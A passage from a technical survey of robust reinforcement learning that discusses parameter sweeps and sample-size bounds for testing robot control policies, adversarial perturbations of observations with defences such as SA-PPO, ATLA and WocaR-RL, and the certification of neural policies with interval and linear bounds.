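Kim and Sreenath varied the mass, inertia, friction and motor torque of a simulated walker, each from 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal value in steps of 0.1, and reported mean returns over five seeds. Most of these values were outside the training range of 0.8 to 1.2, whereas RRLS tests domain randomization inside its training range. Outside the 0.8 to 1.2 range, returns collapsed with ordinary training and declined more slowly with domain randomization. RARL was unstable. Returns stayed highest with the paper's own method, RAPO, which gives extra weight to models on which the policy does badly.

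The return did not always fall steadily as conditions moved away from normal. RAPO did better at 0.5 times the normal inertia than at 0.6 times, so testing only the two ends of a range can miss the worst return.

Kim and Sreenath also simulated a four-rotor drone carrying a load on a flexible cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. For the test, they doubled both limits and the range of random forces.

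| Method | Tracking error in the test | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (PPO) | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| RARL | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| Domain randomization | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| RAPO | 9.4 cm | 0% |

Domain randomization again did better than RARL. The tracking errors cover only the runs that didn't crash, so the figure for ordinary training leaves out the 40% of its runs that did. The tracking errors alone therefore understate the difference between the methods.

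Broader sweeps have also weakened some earlier conclusions. *RE-SAC* first tested its method under changes in gravity, then added a sweep of body mass, inertia and joint damping on four tasks, with 240 training runs in all. The wider sweep gave more conservative results. At the most extreme body masses, three of the five HalfCheetah seeds produced invalid numbers instead of returns, so the published ranks use only the other two. Leaving out failed calculations is often unavoidable, but here it removed results from the hardest settings.

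A sweep can also be too hard to reveal differences between methods. In *GEM* (2026), changing the robot's mass in a maze task reduced every method's performance to almost zero, including that of a simple baseline that copies recorded behaviour. The paper rightly treats that result as uninformative.

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues made a much larger comparison of 20 algorithms, 14 of them robust, under 220 perturbations, with five seeds and 20 runs per condition. Robust methods scored higher on average at all four perturbation strengths, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points on a normalized scale at the mildest to 5.1 at the strongest. These figures are averages over perturbations, so they don't measure worst-case performance.

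In a separate test of individual kinds of perturbation, domain randomization with SAC performed best under changed dynamics and also under delayed actions, which it was not designed to handle. Chen and colleagues conclude that the kind of change a method targets does not reliably predict where it does best.

All of these sweeps ran in simulators, where changing a mass takes one line of code. On hardware, someone has to refit the robot for each value, and a fall can break it. Hardware measurements can still help choose a realistic range. Chen and colleagues, for example, studied a two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. They measured the level of each disturbance on the real platform and marked it on their simulated results.

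### What a sweep leaves out

The grid in RRLS holds each model fixed throughout a run, so it does not test changes during the run, such as gusts of wind or a motor overheating. *Robust-Gymnasium*, a library by Gu and colleagues, has more than 60 tasks and can apply disturbances at every step, once per run or at intervals. In one task, a second robot arm gets in the way of the first. In their tests, OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, did much worse on Ant when gravity and wind varied than when they stayed constant. It also did much worse on Hopper when the lengths of the torso and foot varied.

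The library by Gu and colleagues covers more kinds of change than RRLS, but most of their experiments plot return during training under a given disturbance. These results do not show the lowest return over a stated range.

Kim and Sreenath's sweep changes one of four parameters at a time, so it needs only 41 different models. Testing every combination of the same eleven values per parameter would require $11^4=14{,}641$. RRLS varies at most three parameters per task, although users can change 13 different masses on Ant.

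Robust methods can lose more performance under several disturbances at once than under any one of them alone. Chen and colleagues found this when they tested two of the strongest robust methods, one for learning from recorded data and one for learning in a simulator, on Hopper and on an arm that pushes objects. Both methods fell below half of their undisturbed scores when the disturbances were combined.

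A sweep of masses and friction does not measure the effect of a policy's commands reaching the motors late. In the same tests, delay alone reduced Hopper's score by about two-thirds, because a late correction can make it fall. On a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, the two highest-scoring policies stayed upright in only about a quarter of runs when their actions were delayed.

A sweep that measures only returns can miss damage a policy causes. On a task in which a robot arm opens a drawer, domain randomization and a method called SPiDR both reached 99.6% on the performance measure, so returns alone would not have distinguished them. Chen and colleagues also tracked how far each policy strained the arm's joint limits. SPiDR stayed within the permitted total in 84% of runs, and domain randomization in none.

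A sweep can change only the numbers in the simulator's equations, so it misses errors that those numbers cannot represent. RRLS uses one friction coefficient for the whole world, so its grid cannot include a floor with one wet patch. Loose joints, bending parts and worn gears are also missing unless someone has modelled them. Pinto and colleagues used an adversary partly to avoid listing every such error, but their sweeps, like most later ones, could test only the parameters they had listed.

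## What can a finite number of test runs establish?

The lowest return found in a parameter sweep is, on its own, only an upper bound on the worst-case return. If the parameters are drawn at random from a stated distribution, the results can also be used to bound, with known confidence, how common bad returns are under that distribution. If the parameters are tested on a grid and there is a known limit on how fast the return can change as they vary, the results also give a lower bound on the worst case.

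### Counting failures

Suppose a policy fails in a share $p$ of runs. The chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. For 1,000 runs, this chance falls to 5% when

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx0.003 .$$

A thousand runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the rate were higher, fewer than 5% of 1,000-run tests would have no failures. For $n$ runs without a failure, the limit is close to $3/n$, an approximation that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A single failure in the 1,000 runs raises the limit to about 0.47%.

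The runs must be independent, so each one has to newly sample everything that varies in use. A thousand runs on one robot sample a thousand starting positions but only one robot, so they provide little information about the failure rate across robots that differ in mass.

### The lowest return in a random sample

Now suppose the designer draws $N$ carts at random, runs the policy once on each, and notes the lowest return. If at least one draw lands in the worst 5% of the distribution, then at most 5% of the distribution does worse than the lowest return seen. The conclusion is wrong only if every draw misses the worst 5%, which happens with probability $0.95^N$. In general, to show with confidence $1-\delta$ that at most a share $\varepsilon$ does worse, the designer needs $(1-\varepsilon)^N\le\delta$, or

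$$N\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln(1/(1-\varepsilon))}.$$

For 95% confidence, this gives 59 draws when $\varepsilon$ is 5% and 299 when it is 1%.

*Randomized algorithms for robust control analysis and synthesis have polynomial complexity* (Khargonekar and Tikku, 1996) and *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, 1997) derived this formula independently. Many exact worst-case problems in control are NP-hard, and Khargonekar and Tikku proposed settling for high confidence instead of certainty. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (Chen and Zhou, 2008, written a decade earlier) proves that the formula also holds when many draws give exactly the same result, as when the pole stays up for 500 steps on most carts. Its theorem also covers the second-lowest return, which helps if one freak run would otherwise decide the result. With 93 draws, we can be 95% confident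 that at most 5% of the distribution does worse than the second-lowest return.

None of this bounds the worst case. In the first section's example, the pole fell at once on every cart lighter than 1.1, and 1% of draws were that light. A test with 59 draws has a 55% chance of including none of these carts, and a test with 299 draws has a 5% chance. If every other cart scores 500, the lowest return in a test that misses the light carts is 500. At most 5% of carts do worse than that, but the ones that do have returns close to zero.

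The formula does not depend on the number of uncertain parameters, and *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (2021) applies the same kind of sampling to a drone model with 900 of them. The number does not matter because $\varepsilon$ is a share of the volume of parameter values, but failures within that share can still cover a wide range of each parameter. If a policy fails whenever three parameters are all in the lowest third of their ranges, the failures fill only 3.7% of the volume, which is within the 5% that 59 draws allow.

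Estimating a failure rate takes many more draws than bounding the lowest returns. Tremba, Calafiore and colleagues (2008) used *RACT*, a software toolbox for such tests, to estimate how often a randomly drawn system was stable. They needed 38,005 draws to be 99.9% confident that their estimate, 46%, was within one percentage point of the true rate. At the same confidence, 688 draws are enough to show that at most 1% of the distribution would do worse than the lowest return observed.

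Each cart has been run only once so far, so the bound applies to the return of a single run. If an operator instead wants to know how often the policy succeeds on a given cart, both the carts and the runs on each cart are samples. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem for learned policies that face new tasks. It computes a lower confidence bound on performance in each sampled task, then extends the result to tasks outside the sample.

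Suppose the policy succeeds in all 20 runs on each of 59 randomly sampled carts. With 95% confidence, its true success rate is at least 70% on every one of those carts. Sampling the carts adds another 5% chance of error, so with 90% confidence overall, the policy succeeds at least 70% of the time on at least 95% of all carts in the population.

### The choice of distribution

All of these percentages depend on the distribution the designer chose. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu (1998) point out that the failure probability can be 0 if the distribution avoids the bad parameter values, or 1 if it is concentrated on them. They defend the uniform distribution, partly because it needs the fewest samples to get close to the true extreme when the result changes at a limited rate as the parameters vary.

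But what counts as "uniform" depends on the scale. Suppose a robot slips whenever friction is below 0.2, and the designer samples friction between 0.1 and 3.0. If all values are equally likely, 3.4% of draws fall below 0.2, and 59 draws miss them all about one time in eight. If every doubling of friction is equally likely, 20% of draws fall below 0.2, and 59 draws will almost certainly include at least one. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) notes that the distribution sometimes describes how likely each situation is and sometimes only how much weight the designer gives it. The resulting percentage is a forecast of failures in use only if the distribution describes how likely each situation is.

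Bai and colleagues also give an example in which sampling misses the failures. Their system has four uncertain parameters, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and it fails to settle if the first is exactly 0.01. They drew 4,603 sets of parameters, and all gave stable systems, so with 99% confidence at most 0.1% of the volume does worse than the worst system drawn. That bound is correct because the failures form a slice with no volume, which random draws will practically never hit. A box around zero that contains only stable systems would have to be more than six million times smaller. Bai and colleagues argue that a small risk may be worth taking for such a gain, but that depends on whether anything could push the real system's first parameter towards 0.01.

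### Tests that influence the design

The formula for $N$ holds only if the designer fixes the policy before making the draws. Testing 20 policies on the same 59 carts and keeping the one with the best lowest return gives each policy a chance to look good by luck. To keep 95% confidence whichever policy is chosen, the designer has to divide the permitted 5% error by 20, which raises the number of draws to 117.

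The scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, applied to control, allows the draws to determine the design itself. The designer samples $N$ situations and finds the best design for those alone. If the problem is convex in its $d$ design variables, and

$$N\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+d\Big),$$

then with confidence $1-\beta$ the design meets its requirements in all but a share $\varepsilon$ of situations.

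Campi and colleagues use it to choose two coefficients that cancel a measured disturbance in an uncertain linear system. They also minimize a third design variable, the limit on the output's variance. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=10^{-10}$, the formula gives a sample size of 5,206. The resulting design keeps the variance at or below 1.16 for at least 99% of the systems, with a one in ten billion chance that this is wrong. Settling for 95% confidence would still have required 1,200 samples, so near-certainty about the 99% takes only about four times as many.

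Neural network training is not convex in the network's weights, so the theorem does not cover it. Even if it did, a small network with 10,000 weights would need about 2 million samples for $\varepsilon=0.01$. The simple remedy is to freeze the trained policy and test it on new draws. The lowest return is then the only quantity left to find, and the exact condition behind the scenario formula reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N\le\beta$, as before.

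*A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) tests finished controllers by sampling runs that differ in features such as goals and obstacles. On each run, it evaluates a function meant to stay positive while the system is safe. The result is either a counterexample or a probabilistic guarantee. Lin and Bansal (2024), cited in *From Global to Local* (2026), use scenario optimization to check neural networks that estimate which states can lead to failure.

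### Grids and rates of change

A grid can bound the true minimum if the return cannot change faster than a known rate. Let $x$ be a parameter such as friction, and suppose that changing it by an amount $d$ changes the return by at most $L_xd$. On a grid with spacing $h$ that includes both ends of the range, no value is more than $h/2$ from a grid point, so

$$\min_x J(\pi,x)\;\ge\;\min_i J(\pi,x_i)-\frac{L_xh}{2}.$$

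Ten evenly spaced friction values from 0.1 to 3.0 are $2.9/9 \approx 0.322$ apart, so every value in the range is within about 0.161 of a tested one. If the return can change by at most 5,000 per unit of friction, it can fall below the lowest tested return by at most $5{,}000 \times 0.161 \approx 806$. With this margin, a lowest tested return of 2,000 guarantees a worst-case return of at least 1,194, but a lowest tested return of 500 gives no useful bound. Reducing the margin to 50 takes 146 test points.

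The margin also depends on where the grid points lie. If the ten points start at 0.1 and stop one step short of 3.0, the top of the range is 0.29 from the nearest point, and the margin there is 1,450.

If the grid returns are exact, this is a worst-case bound that needs no distribution or confidence level. However, a valid rate is hard to find. For example, if the pole's largest tilt rises smoothly from 11.9 to 12.1 degrees as the cart gets lighter, it crosses the 12-degree limit that ends a run. The return then drops from 500 to perhaps 40 at a single mass, and no finite rate can bound that drop. Averaging over random starting positions smooths the drop, but the return can still change very steeply with mass.

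Contact with the ground creates similar problems, because a tiny change in friction can determine whether a walking robot's foot clears an obstacle or catches on it. Small differences can also grow during a run. A difference that grows by 1% per step is about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps, so a bound on the return's rate of change derived step by step from the equations of motion is usually far too high to be useful. The steepest slope measured between tested points may underestimate this rate, because the return may change faster somewhere between them. Recording a quantity that changes more smoothly than the return, such as the pole's largest tilt, can help, but the designer still has to prove a bound on its rate of change.

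The number of grid points also grows quickly with the number of parameters. With ten points per axis, $k$ parameters require $10^k$ models. The RRLS benchmark of Zouitine and colleagues includes sets of disturbance forces with six components for its Ant, HalfCheetah and HumanoidStandup robots. Such a grid over six components would take a million runs and would cover only constant forces. The margins also add up, since the return may change along every axis at once.

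Random draws don't avoid this growth if the aim is to get close to the true minimum. Suppose the designer wants a draw that differs from the worst point by at most 5% of the range on every axis. If the worst point is not near an edge, 95% confidence requires 29 draws for one parameter, 2,995 for three and about 3 million for six, roughly three times as many as a grid needs for the same closeness. Bai and colleagues prove that this exponential growth is generally unavoidable for random sampling, even when the rate is known.

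### Searching for failures

A directed search, such as the evolutionary method CMA-ES, uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. It can find a failure in far fewer runs than random testing if returns fall gradually as the test conditions approach those that cause the failure.

Zouitine and colleagues compared the evolutionary search in IWOCS with a version that tries every point on a grid. The grid version had the higher worst-case score in nine of eleven cases and averaged 2.04, compared with 1.88. The evolutionary search probably missed some of the worst cases, although the final scores also come from a uniform grid, which may favour the grid version. The grid version is practical only because these tasks have two or three uncertain parameters.

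Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary against the frozen policy to search over sequences of disturbances, such as a gust at every step. It rewards the adversary both for causing a failure and for using likely disturbances. If the gusts are independent and normally distributed, the penalty for unlikely gusts is proportional to the sum of their squares, which is the energy penalty of the H-infinity game. The penalty for three gusts of one standard deviation is therefore a third of that for a single gust of three standard deviations, so the adversary earns more reward for the three smaller gusts if either sequence would topple the robot. As with any trained adversary, if the search finds no failure, one may still exist.

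Rare-event simulation estimates the probability of failures too rare to count directly. Suppose the pole falls whenever the cart's mass is below 1.01, which is true of 0.1% of carts. A designer who suspects that light carts fail can draw 1,000 carts with masses between 1 and 1.1 and will see about 100 failures. Masses in that range make up 1% of the original distribution, so the estimated failure rate is $10\%\times1\%=0.1\%$. Another version works in stages, restarting many runs from the states in which the pole has tipped furthest. If a tenth of the runs get through each of six stages, the failure probability is one in a million, and 1,000 runs per stage are enough to estimate it.

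Both versions can badly underestimate the risk. If the pole also falls on carts of mass 7, a designer who samples only light carts will never count those failures. The staged version can similarly miss failures that begin without the early warning signs that define the stages. Like ordinary random testing, rare-event simulation estimates a probability under a chosen distribution and does not find the worst case.

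The easiest method for finding a failure depends on the failure's shape. Suppose a policy fails only when friction is between 1.00 and 1.02. Ten evenly spaced points from 0.1 to 3.0 miss this band. A grid of 300 points over the same range is certain to hit it, while 300 random draws miss it about one time in eight. If the tests also vary two parameters that don't affect the failure, a grid of 1,000 points has only ten friction values and still misses the band. A set of 1,000 random draws has 1,000 different friction values and misses it about one time in a thousand. An evolutionary search finds the band quickly if the return declines as friction approaches the band from either side, but if the return is flat everywhere outside the band, it gives the search no guidance.

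A designer can use several of these methods on the same policy but has to keep the results separate. Runs chosen by a search are not independent draws, so they cannot count towards the 59 or 299 runs. If the designer retrains the policy to fix a failure that a search found, the new policy needs a fresh set of random draws, because the earlier ones apply only to the old policy.

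## How well do trained policies withstand false observations?

The tests in the last two sections changed the machine, but a policy can also fail on an unchanged machine if its sensors give false readings. Even very small errors can cause failure when an adversary chooses them. In the video game Pong, an attack that changed each pixel's brightness by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 turned an undefended network's 21–0 wins into 21–0 losses.

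### The state-adversarial model

That result comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which models the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In each true state $s$, an adversary picks a false observation $\hat s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The policy draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$, but the reward and the next state depend on $s$. In robot tasks, $B(s)$ usually contains every observation whose numbers, after rescaling, are each within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ of the true ones.

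For a fixed policy, the worst-case value is the one function that the following update leaves unchanged:

$$(\mathcal{L}^\pi V)(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

This is the robust Bellman operator with the minimum taken over observations instead of dynamics. If the pole is upright and the adversary may report a tilt of 2 degrees, the update computes how the push that the policy would make for a tilted pole affects the upright one. With a table of states, repeated updates converge to the exact worst-case value.

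Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's environment is the policy and the machine together, its action is the false observation, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Any standard algorithm can train such an adversary, but the policy's return against it is again only an upper bound on the policy's worst-case return.

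Finding the best policy is harder. An ordinary finite Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every state, but there may be none when an adversary can falsify observations. Suppose a robot is in room A, where the exit is on the right, or room B, where it is on the left. The adversary can make either room look like the other, and the robot has one attempt to leave, scoring 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A policy that treats the observation as true scores 0 in both rooms. Always going right scores 1 in A and 0 in B, always going left does the reverse, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 in each, so no policy is best from both rooms.

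False observations are difficult to handle because the policy must act the same way on the same observation, whatever the true state. Zhang and colleagues prove by counterexample that a best stationary policy need not exist, and that a random policy can beat every deterministic one. The designer can still settle the trade-off between starting states by deciding how much each one matters. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a result that some policy maximizes the expected return for a known distribution of starting states.

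Memory can also help, as it does against a static adversary that picks the dynamics. If the robot is allowed to try again after failing, it can remember which side it tried and switch to the other.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a larger example. Its agent crosses a grid using an exact table, so no weakness can come from a neural network. An adversary that shifts the reported position by one square makes the agent hit a trap repeatedly. A policy with eight memory states, computed for that adversary, reaches the goal almost as well as if there were no attack. Because the computation assumed a fixed adversary, a new one might still defeat this policy.

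### Three ways to defend a policy

The simplest defence is to attack the policy during training so that it adapts, but in the 2020 experiments this often made the policy worse. On Hopper, a network attacked in half of its training steps scored 174 with no attack at test time, while a network trained with ordinary PPO scored 3,168.

SA-PPO smooths the network by adding a penalty to PPO's training objective. At each visited state, the penalty measures how far any permitted false observation could move the network's average action. One way to compute it is convex relaxation, which passes the whole set of permitted observations through the network layer by layer and returns outer limits on the action.

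The justification is a theorem that bounds the return lost to the best attack by a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found an error in the constant and proved a corrected version:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\;\le\;\frac{2\max|r|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi,\pi^{\text{wc}})\big],$$

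where $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the policy as it behaves under the best attack, and $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the action probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correction raises the constant by only 1%, from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward. The size of the constant matters more. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no attack can cost more than 100, so the bound is informative only when the average distance is below 0.005. The theorem gives a reason to smooth the network but usually no useful figure for the result.

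Smoothing also does not account for how harmful a wrong action would be. An agent that walks along the edge of a cliff can have a very smooth policy and still fall off after a tiny error.

ATLA, from the 2021 study, alternates between training the policy and training an adversary, much as RARL does, but its adversary changes the observations instead of pushing the robot. The policy can therefore learn to avoid places where a false reading would be harmful. Zhang and colleagues also gave the policy memory by using an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

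On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, alternation did little on its own. The lowest return under six kinds of attack was 33, or 716 with memory added, compared with 2,511 for SA-PPO. Combining alternation, memory and smoothing raised the lowest return to 3,765. Memory without an adversary in training gave no protection, and the lowest return was −513.

**Estimating the worst value during training.** WocaR-RL, which Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, introduced, needs no attacker. It trains a second critic $\underline{Q}$ towards the target

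$$r+\gamma\min_{\hat a\in\hat{\mathcal A}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',\hat a),$$

where $\hat{\mathcal A}(s')$ contains every action that a false observation could induce in the next state. Suppose the policy would push with a force of 3, and convex relaxation shows that false readings can shift this to anything between 1 and 6. The target then uses the push in that range with the lowest value. Training raises this pessimistic value along with the ordinary one, and smooths the network most in states where a wrong action is costly.

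The relaxation may include actions that no false observation can produce, so solving it exactly would give a true lower bound on the worst case. The trained critic, like the one in M2TD3, gives only an estimate. Liang and colleagues show that its estimates rise and fall with the measured returns under attack, though on a different scale. WocaR-RL took about half as many training steps as ATLA on three of four robot tasks. A walker trained by alternation hopped on one leg, while the WocaR-RL walker lowered its body.

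### One policy under successive attacks

The Ant results show how much a policy's measured robustness depends on the attack. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested SA-PPO with the same budget as the ATLA study, 0.15. Their returns and standard deviations for the earlier attacks match that study's to the last digit, so the figures very probably describe the same trained policy. The 2020 study's own Ant results don't belong in this comparison because they come from a different algorithm, DDPG, and a budget of 0.2.

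| Attack | Undefended PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA with memory and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,687 | 4,292 | 5,359 |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 4,986 | 5,366 |
| Critic gradient | 4,934 | 4,805 | 5,295 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,759 | 4,662 | 5,240 |
| Robust Sarsa | 268 | 3,412 | 4,136 |
| Learned attacker | −872 | 2,511 | 3,765 |
| PA-AD | −2,580 | −1,296 | 220 |

The critic-gradient attack changes the observation in the direction that most lowers a critic's estimate of the return. It works poorly if the critic is inaccurate. The maximal-action-difference attack needs no critic; it searches for the observation that changes the action most. Robust Sarsa trains a new critic for the frozen policy, with a penalty that discourages large changes in its estimates when the action changes slightly, and then uses that critic's gradient to alter the observation.

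These attacks work one step at a time, while the learned attacker plans ahead because it trains by reinforcement learning on the whole run. It made the undefended Ant walk in the wrong direction, which explains the negative return. But it must choose 111 numbers at every step, one for each part of Ant's observation.

PA-AD splits the attack between a learned "director", which chooses which way to push the robot's action, and an "actor", which uses the policy network's gradients to find a false observation that produces the push. Ant has only eight motors, so the director has far fewer numbers to learn. Both methods would find the best attack with unlimited training, but PA-AD gets closer on Ant because its search is easier.

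The same SA-PPO policy kept 79% of its undisturbed return under Robust Sarsa and 59% under the learned attacker, but its return fell to −1,296 under PA-AD. Its worst-case return could be even lower. An engineer who required a return of 2,000 under attack would have wrongly approved the policy after testing it only against the learned attacker.

Smoothing still helped, since SA-PPO did better than the undefended policy under each of the four strongest attacks. PA-AD also needs access to the policy's network, while the learned attacker only needs to run the policy many times. An attacker without that access might do much less damage. The evidence is also narrow, because each figure is an average over 50 runs of a single policy. The ATLA study chose that policy from 21 because it had the median robustness to four older attacks, and the other 20 might have done better or worse under PA-AD.

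ATLA's fall from 3,765 to 220 shows the risk of training against one kind of attacker. Sun and colleagues replaced the attacker in ATLA with PA-AD, and the resulting policy scored 2,986 against newly trained PA-AD attackers. A careful test needs both PA-AD and the learned attacker, because PA-AD is not always stronger. On HalfCheetah, where the observation has only 17 numbers, the undefended policy scored −660 against the learned attacker and −356 against PA-AD.

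### Retests with thousands of attackers

The strength of a learned attack depends on its training settings. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each method on each of three tasks, using Robust Sarsa, the learned attacker and PA-AD with many different settings. Earlier studies had used between 30 and a few hundred attackers. Each set of attackers took about 1,400 processor-hours. The tasks did not include Ant, so the results do not extend the table above.

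The table below gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under the three kinds of attack. RADIAL is an older defence that trains on the worst action probabilities that false observations could cause.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing alone | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| WocaR-RL without smoothing | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
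| WocaR-RL with smoothing | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

WocaR-RL nearly always failed without smoothing. The original method includes a smoothing term, so this result does not directly test it. But Liang and colleagues had reported that their method still beat ATLA on Hopper with that term removed, and the new results suggest that smoothing contributes more to its robustness than they thought.

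The two new RaC methods adjust the weight on robustness during training, raising it whenever the estimated loss under attack exceeds a chosen limit, set as a share of the return. Training aims to keep losses within this limit but does not guarantee it. RaC-Radial's Hopper policy had a limit of 20% but lost 43% of its return under attack. The comparison is rough because the limit applies to discounted returns, but the gap is large. With a stricter limit of 10%, RaC-Radial's return on HalfCheetah fell to 888 under the Robust Sarsa attack.

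These returns probably overstate how well all the methods perform. Andam and colleagues chose the reported policies partly by their results under attack, whereas the ATLA study reported a median policy. They also use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest quarter of runs, so a policy could fall over in a fifth of its runs without lowering its score. The standard deviations, as high as 2,002 on Walker2d for RaC-Radial, suggest that some runs went badly.

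Other recent work tries to make training against an attacker less resource-intensive or less destructive. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) proposes a defence for algorithms that can reuse data from old runs, and reports that smoothing methods had not held up against stronger attacks. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reports that some defences against attacks that are linked over time need more than 20 hours of training, even on simple robot tasks.

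Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, vary the attack's strength from state to state. A robot in an open field can recover from a badly wrong reading, but the same error on a narrow bridge makes the task impossible and leaves nothing to learn. They therefore try to limit each attack so that the policy can still achieve a set fraction of the gap between the worst-case and undisturbed returns. They report that intermediate fractions produced policies that withstood a wide range of attack strengths without losing performance when undisturbed. Assessing the worst case still requires stronger attackers or a proof of the kind sought in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026).

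### Filters that do more harm than the attack

It would take less work to leave the policy unchanged and filter its observations. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a library for testing such filters and reports 115,200 simulated runs on a lunar-landing task and a motorway-driving task. Its score is the average return over disturbance budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the undisturbed return, so 1 means no loss.

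Averaging the last three observations helped most in the hardest landing case, where it raised a SAC policy's score from 0.59 to 0.75. On the motorway, the attacks had almost no effect on the undefended SAC policy, which scored about 1.00, but averaging lowered its score to between 0.53 and 0.55. A filter that replaces suspicious observations with older ones lowered the score to about 0.16. Mohan and colleagues describe averaging as consistently strong, but their motorway results contradict this.

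The benchmark is useful for catching harmful filters but less useful for measuring robustness. It includes only three gradient attacks and no learned attacker, and it computes each attack against the policy without its filter. An attacker who knew about the averaging could plan for it. One PPO policy on the motorway scored exactly 1.000 under every combination of attack and filter, perhaps because its actions hardly depend on its observations.

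### Ordinary noise and other natural changes

Most sensors make errors without an adversary causing them. The ATLA study also tested uniform random noise within the same budgets, and the results with this noise are the best available evidence on whether this training helps with everyday errors. The table gives returns without noise and then with it.

| Task | Undefended PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA with memory and smoothing |
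|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 → 2,101 | 3,705 → 2,710 | 3,291 → 3,165 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 → 3,007 | 4,487 → 4,867 | 3,842 → 3,927 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 → 5,486 | 3,632 → 3,619 | 6,157 → 6,164 |
| Ant | 5,687 → 5,261 | 4,292 → 4,986 | 5,359 → 5,366 |

Noise reduced the undefended policies' return by 7% to 34% and barely changed that of the ATLA policies. With noise, ATLA scored higher than ordinary training on all four tasks, though only slightly on Ant. SA-PPO was less affected by noise than the undefended policy on every task, but it halved the undisturbed return on HalfCheetah, where the undefended policy scored higher even with noise. Smoothing can also raise the undisturbed return, as it did on Humanoid in the 2020 study, from 5,271 to 6,624.

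Independent noise is an easy case because errors at successive steps partly cancel, which doesn't happen when a sensor always reads slightly high. If that offset is within the adversary's perturbation limit, the adversary could have chosen it, so it can do no more harm than the true worst case, but that worst case is unknown.

Changes to camera images often fall outside the budget. The Atari experiments allow each pixel to change by 1/255 or 3/255 of the brightness scale, and a passing cloud can change it by far more. Training within such a budget gives no reason to expect robustness to shadows, blur or a dirty lens, and Liang and colleagues cite work by Korkmaz indicating that adversarially trained policies may remain sensitive to new kinds of change. Other attacks are too small to occur naturally. PA-AD made an undefended Pong network lose every point with a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth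 of one brightness level. An ordinary 8-bit camera image cannot record a change that small, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the computer.

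## What can be certified when observations are perturbed?

The attacks in the previous section give only upper bounds on a policy's worst-case return. Researchers can also prove lower bounds for neural policies under false observations. These bounds are the main exception to the lack of certificates in robust reinforcement learning. False observations are easier to handle than changed dynamics because they affect the machine only through the policy, which the designer can analyse or modify.

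### Bounds on a single decision

The convex relaxation that SA-PPO and WocaR-RL use during training can also prove limits on a finished policy's actions. Its simplest form, interval bounds, works through the network one neuron at a time. Take an invented network that reads the pole's tilt $y$ and outputs the push

$$u=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y-2).$$

If the true tilt is 2 degrees and the perturbation budget is 1 degree, $y$ lies between 1 and 3. The first ReLU then lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, which bounds the push between $3-2=1$ and $9-0=9$. The push actually ranges from 3 to 7. The bounds are too wide because each combines the lowest value of one neuron with the highest value of the other, and no single reading produces both.

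Linear relaxation preserves this link by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Here $\mathrm{ReLU}(y-2)$ lies between $y-2$ and $(y-1)/2$. Substituting these lines gives $2y+1\le u\le y+4$, so the push lies between 3 and 7, which is its exact range. In larger networks the bounds are wider than the true range, but they remain valid.

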